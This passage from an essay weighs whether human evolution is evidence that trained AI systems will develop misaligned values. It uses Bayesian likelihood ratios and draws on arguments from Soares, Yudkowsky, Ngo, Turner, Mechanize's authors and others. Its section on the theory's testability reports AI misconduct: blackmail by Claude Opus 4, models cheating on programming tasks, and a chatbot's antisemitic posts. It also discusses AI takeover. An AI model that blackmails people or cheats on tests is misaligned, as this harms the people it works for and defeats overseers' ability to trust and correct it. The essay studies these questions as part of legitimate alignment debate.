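Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general cause tends to give trained systems values that differ from their training objective, under gradient descent as well as natural selection. If *G* is false, the human mismatch came only from causes specific to evolution, such as our ancestors' lack of any concept of IGF. Then

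P(*G* | mismatch) / P(not *G* | mismatch) = [P(*G*) / P(not *G*)] × [P(mismatch | *G*) / P(mismatch | not *G*)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted what happened.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a general cause of mismatch exists. They think the causes specific to evolution made a mismatch 95% likely by themselves, and that adding a general cause would have made it 99% likely. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so seeing the mismatch raises their confidence in a general cause from 50% to only 51%.

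The result changes if the causes specific to evolution were weaker:

| Chance of the human mismatch without a general cause | Belief in *G* after seeing it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 82% | 55% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 1% | 99% |

The second row is for someone who is 80% sure that the causes specific to evolution were strong enough to give the 95% figure, and who would otherwise use 30%. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%. Doubt about the mechanism therefore gives the human case some weight, but not much. The last row is close to Pope's description of Soares's reasoning about the sharp left turn, in which the human outcome would be nearly impossible without a general cause.

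In Mowshowitz's imagined history, humans end up valuing IGF. With the original figures, the chance of that was 1% if *G* is true and 5% if it is false, so seeing it would have reduced the belief in *G* from 50% to 17%. Mowshowitz can therefore be right that this outcome would have been important evidence, while Pope is nearly right that the actual outcome is no evidence at all. The actual outcome is weak evidence, because it was likely whether or not *G* is true.

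One could instead treat evolution as the first trial of a process that produces general intelligence. If every rate of mismatch seemed equally likely beforehand, one mismatch in one trial would make the chance of a mismatch in the next two in three. But this calculation assumes that AI training is a second trial of the same kind, which the critics deny. Even if *G* were certain, it would support only a forecast of mismatch, and a forecast of catastrophe would need further premises.

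### Sorting good proposals from bad

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, commented to Soares that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. We therefore can't use the human example to tell whether a given proposal exploits a useful difference.

For the delivery robot, engineers might propose training it for longer in the same buildings, or adding buildings where green doors lead to cupboards. Only the second proposal works, but we can't tell that from the human example, because "Evolution didn't make humans value IGF" sounds like an objection to both.

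Ngo also warned that even a deep similarity may not support a forecast. Soares thinks that learning to reason well and learning to pursue goals coherently draw on much the same structure, and that an AI that becomes very good at science will therefore pursue goals coherently too. Ngo imagined someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are fundamentally the same. This person might have predicted that people who could harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making one kilogram of matter would take all the energy a one-gigawatt power station produces in almost three years. Similarly, AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursues goals in the way Soares fears.

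Ronny Fernandez shares many of MIRI's concerns but likes analogies with evolution only as illustrations. He says they didn't convince him, and he doubts they convinced the people who use them. He is concerned because he thinks ideal agency, meaning the effective pursuit of some goal, has a short description, while human values and corrigibility do not. He therefore expects a search for capable systems to find agents easily, but rarely ones with the values we want.

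If Fernandez is right about what convinced people, refuting the analogy wouldn't affect their main reasons. But an illustration adds no support to the conclusion it illustrates, so the vividness of the story of human evolution shouldn't make them more confident. Fernandez's argument also has to account for language models, which already have concepts of many human values before developers train them to behave well.

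### Yudkowsky's warning about surface resemblance

Yudkowsky himself warned against weak analogies in a June 2008 essay. According to a summary quoted in *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (MinibearRex, 2012), he argued that studying one thing rarely explains another unless the two are especially similar "on a deep level". In a related essay, he criticized people who expected neural networks to be intelligent because brains contain neurons. He compared this to expecting a computer to walk because it was built in the shape of a little person.

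In 2023, Turner used these essays to argue against Yudkowsky. Neural networks did become the basis of modern AI, so Turner thought Yudkowsky had been too quick to dismiss the comparison with brains. He saw the same fault in Yudkowsky's claim that a network won't learn "don't steal" as a child does. Turner wanted an argument about which values gradient descent tends to produce, and thought Yudkowsky had mostly pointed out that humans got their values through evolution.

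One commenter defended the 2008 essays by saying that Yudkowsky had rejected a bad argument for neural networks, not neural networks themselves. Someone can deny that sharing one feature with the brain makes a machine intelligent and still expect neural networks to succeed for other reasons. Another commenter found this defense too generous, because Yudkowsky had sounded very doubtful that anyone could build AI without understanding intelligence. Turner agreed that he had presented some of his own interpretations as Yudkowsky's statements.

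The defenders' reading of the essays is fair, but it doesn't save the argument from evolution. If a network must closely resemble a brain before anyone can draw conclusions from brains, then by the same standard gradient descent must closely resemble natural selection for human evolution to be evidence about AI, and it isn't enough to call both optimization. One supporter of the analogy replied that it only draws attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, and that people can then set evolution aside.

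An analogy is a reasonable source of ideas to test. The Wright brothers got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching birds, but they still had to build aircraft to find out whether it worked.

People can also choose whichever analogy suits their conclusion. *Against most AI risk analogies* makes this criticism of a long list of comparisons, including Soares's apes and Yudkowsky's description of AI as an unseen actress playing a character for now.

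### Whether the theory can fail a test

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, revived the dispute in November 2025 with their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They call the book's theory unfalsifiable because they can't find any predictions it makes about existing AI that could turn out to be false. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence.

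The book's supplement lists six kinds of AI misconduct as evidence of alien drives. They include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, and antisemitic posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are distinctly human.

S.K. responds that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared, is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. adds that human-like drives would be little comfort, since many Germans came to support the Nazis.

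Spirals are a better example of an alien drive than flattery is, but nobody used the theory to predict them. A theory that predicts only that something strange will happen is hard to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares could make theirs easier to test by stating in advance which behaviours would count as alien and how common they expect them to be.

Barnett and colleagues also object to the supplement's claim that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives. They say the same reasoning would suggest that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone. The supplement's narrow claim is correct, though. Developers train chatbots to seem friendly whatever the chatbots' values are, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

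We trust coworkers not to poison us mainly because we know from long experience that they almost never do. We have no such experience with AI that could take over. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day in unfamiliar situations and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no known model could survive without humans, so even a badly misaligned one would gain nothing from trying to kill them.

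Like Pope, Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare AI training with human learning. They say that someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. answers that people have sex outside marriage even in societies that condemn it. Upbringing may therefore predict people's moral opinions better than their conduct, and a powerful AI's conduct matters more than its opinions.

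### Evidence from the case itself

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post, objects to relying on a broad comparison when direct evidence is available. Its example is the argument that most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so the Russo-Ukrainian war must have had fewer than a million. Figures for past wars could help with a rough estimate before a war begins, but once it is under way, even poor evidence about that war is much more useful. According to the post, analogies with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but experiments on trained AI have since made them obsolete.

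The post also argues that perhaps no genome of reasonable size could make every adult care only about spreading genes. If so, selection's failure to produce one is almost no evidence about how well it finds solutions that do exist.

One commenter thought the post had misdescribed its opponents. In the commenter's view, the opponents' real argument is the abstract point that a low training error doesn't show what a system will do in new conditions, as the delivery robot illustrates. The commenter considered human evolution only one piece of evidence for that point.

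A friend asked the post's author for a better analogy, and the author had none. The author suggested that someone learning how rockets move in space has to study it directly, because nothing in everyday life moves that way.
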